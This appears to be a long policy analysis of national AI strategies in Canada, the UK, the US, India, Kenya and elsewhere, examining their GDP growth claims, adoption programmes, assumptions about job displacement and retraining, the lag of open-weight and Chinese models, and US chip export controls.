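The Canadian government hopes to support a 3 percent increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". Canada's economy produces a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3 percent of one year's output is about $100 billion. The larger figure makes more sense as a total over several years, and Hemmadi and Osman report it as a cumulative gain by 2031.

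The Prime Minister of Canada calls the $200 billion "additional" growth, but a gain of 3 percent over five years is about 0.6 percent a year, which is within the 0.3 to 1.1 percent that the Government of Canada cites for AI without the strategy. Unless the 3 percent comes on top of that, the economy might gain the promised amount even if the strategy achieved nothing. An official said the government had modelled a high-adoption scenario, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada unveils a national AI strategy promising 250,000 jobs*, but the government names neither the model nor its author.

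Other Canadian estimates are similar in size to the government's total but cover different periods. The government's total covers about five years, which comes to about $40 billion a year if spread evenly. The Conference Board of Canada's *Canada's AI Economy* (2025) gives a figure of up to $185 billion over two decades, or about $9 billion a year. The government also cites an estimate, without a source, in which generative AI alone adds $187 billion a year by 2030. The same number appears in a report that the consultancy Accenture produced for Microsoft, which sells generative AI.

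Deloitte's estimate is lower than Accenture's, at up to $78 billion in productivity gains across 13 sectors by 2030 (Lowey, 2025, *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada's GDP and productivity*). Deloitte made it for Scale AI, an industry group that the federal government funds to promote AI. Scale AI's *Homegrown AI for Canada's Economy* (2025) estimates a five-year gain of $18 billion for finance, manufacturing and retail together if adoption is slow and $33 billion if it is fast. These figures also assume that AI will not change wages.

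The British figure is easier to trace. When it launched its AI plan in January 2025, the UK government said AI could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade "if AI is fully embraced". It took this figure from the IMF, which had estimated in April 2024 that AI could raise British productivity by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, or as much as 16 percent in total (Williams, 2024, *IMF predicts AI could boost UK economic growth by 16%*). The 16 percent is the top of the annual range compounded over ten years (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16).

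Britain's economy produces a little under £3 trillion a year, and 16 percent of that is about £470 billion. The £47 billion is apparently one tenth of this, so annual output would rise by that much each year and be about £470 billion higher by the tenth year. The government thus used the top of the range and assumed complete adoption, but its wording makes the result sound smaller than it is.

The IMF itself was more cautious, listing AI adoption in its 2024 report on the UK economy as an "upside risk", meaning something that might raise growth above its forecast. Two years later, Bellon and colleagues cited a range for the UK of only 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. The drop is a little smaller than it looks, because the newer range is for total factor productivity, which usually rises by less than output per worker.

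British ministers have also switched sources and now cite the OECD's range for the UK, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. They convert this into £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output by 2030. The old figure would have implied about £235 billion after five years.

BCG's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity* forecasts a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year, and adds up the extra output over ten years to get between £400 billion and £1 trillion. The government's original 1.5 percent a year would come to about £2.5 trillion if added up the same way, so the £47 billion headline figure rests on a much more optimistic forecast than the £1 trillion one.

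India's 2018 national AI strategy, written by the government think tank NITI Aayog, cited an Accenture estimate that AI could raise the country's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. Accenture, which sells AI services, treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, and compared ordinary growth with growth in an economy that had already absorbed AI. It therefore assumed the spread of AI that a national strategy is supposed to bring about.

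Egypt's 2025 strategy aims to raise the information and communications technology sector's share of GDP to 7.7 percent by 2030. That sector includes phone companies, so Egypt could meet the target with hardly any AI. The target also includes no estimate of what AI would add to the rest of the economy.

| Estimate | Country | Extra growth, percentage points a year | What it assumes about adoption |
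|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.1 | Firms automate 23 percent of exposed work |
| Bellon and colleagues, citing earlier IMF work | UK | 0.1 to 0.5 (total factor productivity) | Regulation and wages affect which uses pay |
| BCG | UK | 0.3 to 0.8 | Broad use, with deeper use in the most exposed sectors |
| Forecasts cited by the Government of Canada | Canada | 0.3 to 1.1 | Not stated |
| Filippucci and colleagues | G7 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 15 to about 60 percent of firms by 2034 |
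| Accenture, cited by NITI Aayog | India | 1.3 | The economy has absorbed AI |
| IMF in 2024, cited by the UK government | UK | 0.9 to 1.5 | AI is "fully embraced" |

The governments that promote their plans with one large number have mostly chosen estimates that assume high adoption. These estimates are reasonable for describing potential gains, but it would be a mistake to plan public spending as if those gains were expected.

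### What governments buy to speed up adoption

The Canadian government calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on AI use, so it plans to offer free AI training to everyone, launch an online tool to help firms find uses for AI, introduce a label for trustworthy products, and buy Canadian AI itself. It is also putting $500 million into regional grants and loans, and lending SMEs money for AI tools through LIFT, a $500 million programme at the BDC. During the 2025 election the governing Liberals also promised to refund 20 percent of what SMEs spend on adopting AI, but Hemmadi and Osman point out that the strategy leaves this out.

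These programmes are small compared with the target. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so going from 19 to 60 percent would require more than 400,000 new adopters. LIFT is meant to help just over 1,000 firms. The regional programme offers at least $125,000 per project, so its new money can pay for 4,000 projects at most. If the government divided the whole $1 billion among the new adopters, each would get less than $2,500. Any firm can use the training, the online tool and the existing tax breaks, but the target strongly implies that most businesses will adopt AI with little or no direct help, probably because AI comes with software they already use.

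Firms' survey answers also cast doubt on the choice of loans. Only 10.6 percent of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that cost limited their use of AI, while 40 percent said AI was not relevant. A loan doesn't help a firm that sees no use for AI. LIFT also pairs firms with advisers, who may help firms more than the financing does.

In Britain, 71 percent of firms in a government study cited a lack of identified uses as a barrier to adopting AI, and 60 percent cited limited skills. The UK government has responded with a £100 million fund for trying out AI tools in working businesses, and one of its advisers proposes "lighthouse" factories to show other manufacturers what AI can do. China's plan for manufacturing, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, takes a similar approach and calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Demonstrations help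 firms that lack ideas for using AI more than loans do, provided that good uses exist and the firms just haven't heard of them.

Governments can also adopt AI themselves. The UK government reports that the National Health Service now uses AI to help read a third of its chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Canada wants the state to be an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, but it has a poor record of buying from innovative firms. It sharply cut back its last programme for doing so in February 2024, after departments consistently spent less than required. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, agrees with the government's diagnosis but argues that whether the strategy raises productive capability or "settles into subsidy" will depend on execution.

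Canada's government argues for privacy law, online safety law and testing of AI models partly by saying that people won't use AI unless they trust it. Yet business adoption tripled between 2024 and 2026, even though Canada ranked 42nd out of 47 countries for trust in AI. If firms adopt AI whether or not the public trusts it, safety laws will do less for growth than ministers suggest. The laws would still be worth having for the harm they prevent, but a finance minister who supported them as a growth policy might no longer do so.

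### Is adoption really the bottleneck?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for concentrating on adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that when a technology has uses across the whole economy, as machine tools, electricity and computers do, the country that spreads it most widely gains the advantage. This differs from the common view that a country gets ahead by dominating a new industry and keeping its profits.

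In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry and electrical science, but the United States spread mechanised production through more of its industry and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because American firms used computers across far more of the economy. He attributes such differences largely to *skill infrastructure*, meaning the schools, colleges and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to local needs.

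The British government similarly argues that the benefits of earlier technologies went mostly to those who adopted them best. Ding's theory supports adoption policies such as broad technical education and close links between colleges and firms, but it gives little reason to expect much from a short online course or a one-off loan. It is also about which country gets ahead over several decades, so it offers no particular support for a target eight years away.

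Current data give Ding's view some support. Firms in rich countries can mostly buy the same AI models, yet the Canadian government puts SME adoption at 8 percent in Canada, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. Differences between surveys may explain part of the gap, but differences in model capability can't explain the rest. When Bellon and colleagues compared adoption across countries, skills explained more of the variation than infrastructure or openness to trade. They also estimate that halving regulatory constraints and expanding AI skills in the UK would together raise the output gains from AI by two thirds, though those gains may be small to begin with. If AI would otherwise add 3 percent to output, these changes would raise that to 5 percent.

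The evidence that capability is the bottleneck comes from differences between industries and over time. In Canada, 42 percent of businesses in information and culture use AI, compared with 9 percent in construction and less than 5 percent in farming. Those are roughly the industries where the OECD finds the most and the fewest tasks exposed to AI. Builders who say that AI is irrelevant may be right, because a chatbot can't lay bricks, and literacy courses won't change that. Canadian adoption also tripled before most of the strategy's money was available, while the models were improving quickly. Falling prices and word of mouth probably helped too, so the timing is weak evidence at best.

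The two accounts are compatible. The OECD's formula multiplies capability by adoption, so a shortage of either limits growth. AI's capabilities seem to determine how many firms have a use for it, while skills and management affect how quickly a country's firms adopt it compared with their rivals. Adoption policy is therefore a sensible way to keep up with Germany, but it is much less likely to produce a $200 billion gain.

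Ding's history may also be a poor guide if AI changes much faster than earlier technologies did. Unlike the electric motor, AI might help design its successors. If AI research were automated, a country a year behind could be using much weaker tools, and adopting them widely might not make up the difference. Ding's argument also depends on countries having access to the technology when they don't lead in it. Bellon and colleagues estimate that even moderate disruption of access to foreign models could cause large losses of output in the UK.

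A government could track the share of businesses that call AI irrelevant to help work out what is holding back adoption. If that share falls fastest where advisers and demonstration projects are active, firms probably lacked information. If it falls in construction and farming when better robots go on sale, with or without a programme, the technology's limited abilities were the obstacle, and the money for loans and courses might do more good elsewhere. Statistics Canada plans to start publishing new figures in 2027 on how businesses use AI and the benefits and difficulties they report.

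## What do they assume will happen to jobs?

If AI lets a bank's staff handle twice as many loan applications, the bank can lend more, dismiss some of them, or stop replacing those who leave. Output per worker rises in each case, so a forecast of higher productivity says little about how many people will have jobs. A strategy can make one of three assumptions about that:

- *Assistance*: AI mostly helps people do their existing jobs.
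- *Slow displacement*: AI takes over some occupations, but slowly enough for workers to train for others.
- *Fast displacement*: AI takes over work faster than new work appears.

Literacy schemes, which teach people to use AI tools, suit a future in which AI assists workers. They do little for a translator whose clients no longer want translators. That person needs retraining for another occupation. If there are too few other occupations, people need an income from a source other than work, possibly for many years.

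Fast displacement would probably also require tax changes. Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. If wages fell while profits rose, a government would lose revenue just as more people needed help, unless it taxed profits or wealth more heavily.

Ordinary unemployment insurance is poorly suited to fast job displacement because benefits normally last only up to 26 weeks in most American states and up to 45 weeks in Canada. A government that relies on them is assuming that most people will find new work within a year.

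According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling wants governments to respond to a lasting fall in demand for workers by aiming for full employment rather than giving people cash. Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan also depends on the government managing to tax those gains.

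### What the governments offer workers

The Government of Canada sets targets for jobs as well as for training. By 2031 it wants to help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption and to create up to 90,000 jobs and work opportunities for young people. Half of the 90,000 are student work placements and summer jobs, which end after a few months. Another 35,000 come from schemes such as the Skills for Success Program, and 10,000 from Mitacs, an organisation that places researchers and students with companies.

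The larger target, 250,000, is about 1 percent of Canadian employment, and it counts only new jobs. A firm that hired two AI specialists and didn't replace five departing clerks would add two to the total. Canada could therefore meet the target while employment fell.

Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, has projected an initial loss of 550,000 jobs by 2030 as businesses restructure around AI and automation. CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* reports that officials neither accepted nor disputed the figure when asked about it, and said they would "monitor the impacts of potential displacements". The projection and the strategy's job pledge could both be right, in which case Canada would have about 300,000 fewer jobs if nothing else changed.

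The Canadian government recognises some of the danger to jobs. A diagram in *AI for All* lists "entry-level roles shrinking" as a barrier, with job placements and mid-career reskilling among the solutions. But the government also plans to spread AI literacy in the female-dominated sectors "most exposed to early disruption". Literacy helps those women only if AI changes their jobs without eliminating them, so this measure strongly implies that the government expects AI to assist them.

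To support its approach, the government cites an OECD survey in which 80 percent of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The OECD ran that survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and asked only people who were in work, so it couldn't have shown whether others had lost their jobs because of AI.

The US Action Plan promises a "worker-first AI agenda". It asks the Treasury to clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free, which is consistent with its prediction that AI will complement workers. It also prepares for slow displacement by funding rapid retraining and giving states guidance on training people before they lose their jobs. The research hub at the Department of Labor is meant to study a range of outcomes, but the plan includes no policy for the worst of them.

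The UK government aims to give 10 million workers, nearly a third of the workforce, AI skills by 2030, largely through short courses. In January 2026 it announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the labour market and advise ministers. The training target strongly implies that knowing how to use AI will keep people employable. The unit would be useful under any of the three assumptions.

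China's AI Plus opinions call for officials to assess the risks of AI to employment, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, and expand skills training. Canada similarly supports "pro-worker" industrial AI. Steering can work for a machine designed for one factory task, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model, because one employer can use it to help accountants and another can use it to replace them.

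South Korea aspires to an "AI basic society" in which everyone shares the benefits. The phrase doesn't commit the government to paying anyone, although President Lee Jae-myung campaigned for a universal basic income in 2022. India's guidelines and Kenya's strategy rely mainly on education and training.

| Government | Main measures for workers | Assumption they fit best | Provision for large-scale displacement |
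|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI training, retraining, research hub | Assistance, with a hedge for slow displacement | Retraining money and study of several outcomes |
| Canada | Literacy, youth placements, mid-career training | Assistance | Monitoring |
| United Kingdom | Short AI courses for 10 million workers | Assistance | A unit to monitor and advise |
| European Union | AI skills programmes | Assistance | An adviser's proposals on tax and welfare, not yet policy |
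| China | Training, steering of innovation towards job creation | Slow displacement | Assessment of employment risks |
| Japan | AI skills, use of AI to relieve labour shortages | Assistance | General skills measures |
| South Korea | AI education, promise of shared benefits | Assistance | General skills measures |
| India | AI education and skills programmes | Assistance | General skills measures |
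| Kenya | Development of AI talent and digital skills | Assistance | General skills measures |

The American plan is the clearest on how to help people who have already lost their jobs to AI. None of the measures in the table would support people who had no new job to move into. Governments may still think mass job losses of this kind are possible, since they could extend their existing welfare systems in an emergency, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they would have to design and fund that response after the losses had begun.

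Monitoring helps only if the figures arrive in time. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) argues that official statistics come from systems built for slower-moving economies, and don't track AI adoption or its effects quickly enough or in enough detail. Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in how governments respond, but the complaint is reasonable. Canada's strategy, for example, used an adoption figure that was already a year old.

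### How long must the new job last?

Retraining pays off only if the new occupation remains human work for longer than the training takes, by enough to repay its cost. Suppose that a course lasts *T* years and costs *C*, including any pay the worker gives up to attend. Afterwards the worker earns *g* more per year than without the course. If AI takes over the new occupation *H* years after the course begins, then, ignoring interest, the course breaks even when

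*g* × (*H* − *T*) ≥ *C*, or *H* ≥ *T* + *C*/*g*.

Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, a review by David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, provides realistic values. They combined 56 randomised American studies. For each person offered a place, training cost about $13,000 and raised earnings by about $1,000 a year. If a one-year course had those average results, then

*H* ≥ 1 + 13,000/1,000 = 14 years.

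A worker who started in January 2027 would need the new occupation to last until 2041. With interest at 3 percent a year, the wait would be nearly 18 years.

Better courses can recover their cost much sooner. Roodman and Massenkoff found that a few "sector programs", which work with employers in a growing industry and place people directly in its jobs, produced gains several times larger. If the gain were $4,000 a year at the same cost, the new job would have to last only until 4.25 years after the course began. But if the worker also gave up $30,000 in wages to attend, the total cost would rise to $43,000 and the required time to almost 12 years.

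| One-year course | Total cost | Extra earnings per year | Years the occupation must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average results | $13,000 | $1,000 | 14 |
| Four times the average gain | $13,000 | $4,000 | 4.25 |
| Four times the average gain, with $30,000 of lost wages | $43,000 | $4,000 | 11.75 |

These figures may be too pessimistic for people whose old jobs have disappeared. They give up little income by studying, and because they might otherwise be unemployed, a course that leads to a lasting job could raise their earnings by far more than $1,000 a year. Short courses also need a smaller increase in pay to break even. Canada's AI training for energy workers costs about $1,800 per person, so an increase of $600 a year would cover it in three years.

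The condition is hardest to meet for work done entirely on a computer. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has recently been growing about tenfold a year, so the tools could change a lot during a one-year course. In two of GO-Science's scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030. In those scenarios, even the course with the $4,000 gain would probably lose money if it trained people for that work, unless laws required a human worker or customers insisted on one.

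Some computer science graduates may already have had this experience. Students who began a four-year degree in September 2022 enrolled before ChatGPT was released and graduated in 2026. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the job market for some recent graduates, especially in computing, was as tough as in a major recession. Their degrees may still pay off over a whole career, but the forecast that computing was a safe choice has done badly so far.

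Retraining also has to move workers into safer occupations than the ones they left, and past programmes have seldom done this. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed more than 23 million records from the main federal training programme between 2017 and 2023. The programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and many went back to their old field. Heck raised a related problem in testimony to a US Senate committee. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are "gateway" jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, which people use to move up to better-paid work.

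A national retraining programme would be affordable, at least in the United States. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million American workers (range: six to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. At $13,000 each, training the other 9.4 million would cost about $120 billion, or $12 billion a year over a decade. The greater difficulty is that the average course has so little effect. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

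### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence of harm to jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by exposure, roughly how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

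Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others. The ratio is

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising.

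Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data by comparing young workers with older ones, and exposed jobs with other jobs. In employer-based records, young people's relative employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent. In a household survey, the drop was 12 percent, but when they weighted small and large groups of workers equally, it was only 2 percent, with wide uncertainty.

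The same calculation gives a fall of about 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–2009 recession, long before generative AI. A weak job market can therefore produce a gap of this size without AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions. Recently their employment has held up, and the United States has not been in a recession. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the recent gap, though high interest rates could also have discouraged hiring.

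Danish data show that chatbots have had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compares people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not, and rules out effects of more than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs. A March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again finds no effect on earnings or hours, even though most employers in these occupations now have chatbot initiatives.

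This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not replace many Danish workers. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which could do far less when the surveys took place.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes a study by Yale's Budget Lab that also found stability, with no large shift in the mix of American occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force, so a measure covering everyone could easily miss a decline confined to them.

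*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US in November 2026, gives the most alarming total. It extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment and compares it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown report that the trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, roughly 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

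The missing 1.5 million jobs are the difference between a trend and the actual outcome, and nobody has traced them to AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had changed how they worked, so AI probably explains little of its first year. RAISE US has an interest in the subject. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it is a non-profit with more than $500 million for new kinds of education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. This interest isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, which fit the payroll data fairly well.

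The evidence supports the assumption that AI will assist most experienced workers, but not that it will assist young people trying to enter exposed occupations. It does not yet show fast displacement across a whole economy. However, the payroll data end in June 2026, and employers may take years to reorganise around tools that are only months old.

Governments that expect displacement to begin with layoffs may offer the wrong help. The American plan directs retraining money to people who lose their jobs to AI, and unemployment insurance generally requires a work history. A graduate who can't find a first job may qualify for neither. Canada's placements suit this problem better, but a subsidised summer job leads to a career only if employers still want beginners when the subsidy ends. Companies that hire too few beginners now may also face a shortage of experienced workers later.

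### Plans that depend on exporting services

India and Kenya have an additional difficulty, because many of their service jobs, and their plans for more, depend on foreign companies continuing to pay for human labour. Kenya's government trains young people for online work through its Ajira programme and promotes the country as an outsourcing centre. In India, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) warned that technology and customer service could lose about two million jobs by 2031, but could gain up to four million with the right policies.

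Call centres are an early test. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising in every previous quarter since 2009. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

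In principle, a fall of about 2 percent a year gives a government time to help workers retrain. But of the workers in these middle-income countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 percent reached the better jobs growing nearby, in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

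The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI can increase demand for foreign workers by helping them serve customers in other languages. Automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, according to research cited in Fortune (2026). Lower costs might also lead companies to offer telephone support they previously thought too expensive.

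That could also happen in India and Kenya, and a global average is a poor guide to either country. But the Philippine industry may be growing while offering less to beginners, since The Straits Times identifies entry-level opportunities as the remaining challenge. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has started to take over tasks that Filipino and Indian workers used to handle. If a government promotes outsourcing mainly to employ young people, total employment could look healthy for some time after the policy has stopped achieving that goal.

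Training call-centre workers to use AI is still sensible while clients want people to answer calls. It offers little protection if an American insurer decides to use software instead, because the Kenyan government cannot delay that decision or easily tax the savings. Workers in Kenya would lose their income while most of the gain went to a company abroad, so income support would be hardest to fund in the countries where such exports matter most. India has a large domestic economy that might absorb some of these workers. Kenya has a much smaller one, which gives its government more reason to track how many beginners its outsourcing firms hire and to develop other sources of work before total employment in outsourcing starts to fall.

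## Who do they assume will control advanced models and computing power?

When AI takes over people's work, much of the income goes to whoever owns the models and the computers that run them. Governments have based public spending and trade policy on two different forecasts of who those owners will be.

One forecast is *concentration*, in which a few firms keep the best models and whoever has the most compute gets a lasting lead, because more chips let a developer train larger models, test more ideas and run more AI agents. If those agents speed up AI research, the lead could grow.

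The other is *commoditisation*, in which models become cheap and interchangeable soon after release. Other developers catch up by learning from published methods, finding ways to train with less compute, or using *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing fear of commoditisation, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. Access to AI and skill in using it would then matter more than owning a model.

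Both forecasts could be partly right, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, while every additional chip has to be manufactured. Even if every country had the same model, a country with ten times as many chips as another could run about ten times as many copies.

| Instrument | Forecast it depends on | Result if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Compute stays decisive and a lead lasts | Chinese developers keep up, and American firms lose sales |
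| US promotion of open-weight models | The risks of release stay tolerable | Dangerous models circulate and nobody can recall them |
| EU gigafactories | European clusters will be large enough to train competitive models | Developers train elsewhere |
| Canada's public supercomputer | A mid-sized domestic machine will still be useful | Researchers rent foreign capacity |
| South Korea's national models | A follower's own model will be worth having | Users choose better or cheaper foreign models |
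| China's support for open-weight releases | Wide use is worth more than exclusive ownership | Rivals benefit from Chinese research for free |
| Indian and Kenyan adoption plans | Foreign models and chips stay available | Services lose the technology they run on |

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is close to the gap between China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

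Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. Estimates for hacking ability alone appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Recent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
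| Raschka, general ability, on the day of release | 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 | 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026), and broadly the same since |
| Barry, hacking | No earlier figure | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) |

On general tests the lag has shown no clear trend for more than two years. In hacking it has narrowed.

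The true lag is probably longer than these figures. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it is not significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months. Closed labs also don't release all of their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, whereas Raschka puts that model further behind than the Llama model before it. The measures are therefore too inconsistent to show whether the gap has changed by a few weeks.

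Percentage gaps are even less reliable. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, the best open model scores 337 and the best closed one 368, a gap of about 8 percent. Neither percentage means much, because each depends on where the index puts its zero.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. When the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, a four-month lag meant that the leader could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower could (2^(4/7)). At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 2.2 times as long.

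### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies need a licence to buy such chips anywhere in the world, as Quartz (2026) reported, but they could still use chips that someone else owned.

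According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, remote access to foreign clouds gives China the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. In October the forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also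 adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The rule therefore restricts much more than frontier training, including clusters that a company might use to serve customers or run experiments. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a company would need more than 1,300 unlinked sites to get the equivalent of a million H100s without a licence.

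These controls strongly imply that compute will stay decisive, since they would cost American companies sales and achieve little if it didn't. They also need a lead that lasts long enough to matter. A simple model gives a rough idea of how long that could be. Suppose that a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute, that its compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* a year. The follower can match the leader's current model after

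*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*a* × *g*) years.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of *k* ≈ 7. They estimate that new capacity grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. With these values, the model gives a lag of 5 to 12 months.

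Chinese developers have mostly done better than that. Distillation and rented chips probably explain part of this, though national totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one company can use for one AI model. In this model, halving China's compute would add only about two to four months to the lag. The resulting lag would be close to that in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

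A few extra months might be very valuable to the American government in a crisis, or if it used them to negotiate, but they don't amount to lasting control of the technology. But the model assumes that better methods spread to everyone. If an American lab automated its research and kept the results secret, the lag could become much longer, and the case for export controls would be stronger.

Chinese companies behave as if compute matters. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that even before the rule, Nvidia had limited how much capacity its overseas partners could rent to them, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases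 to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

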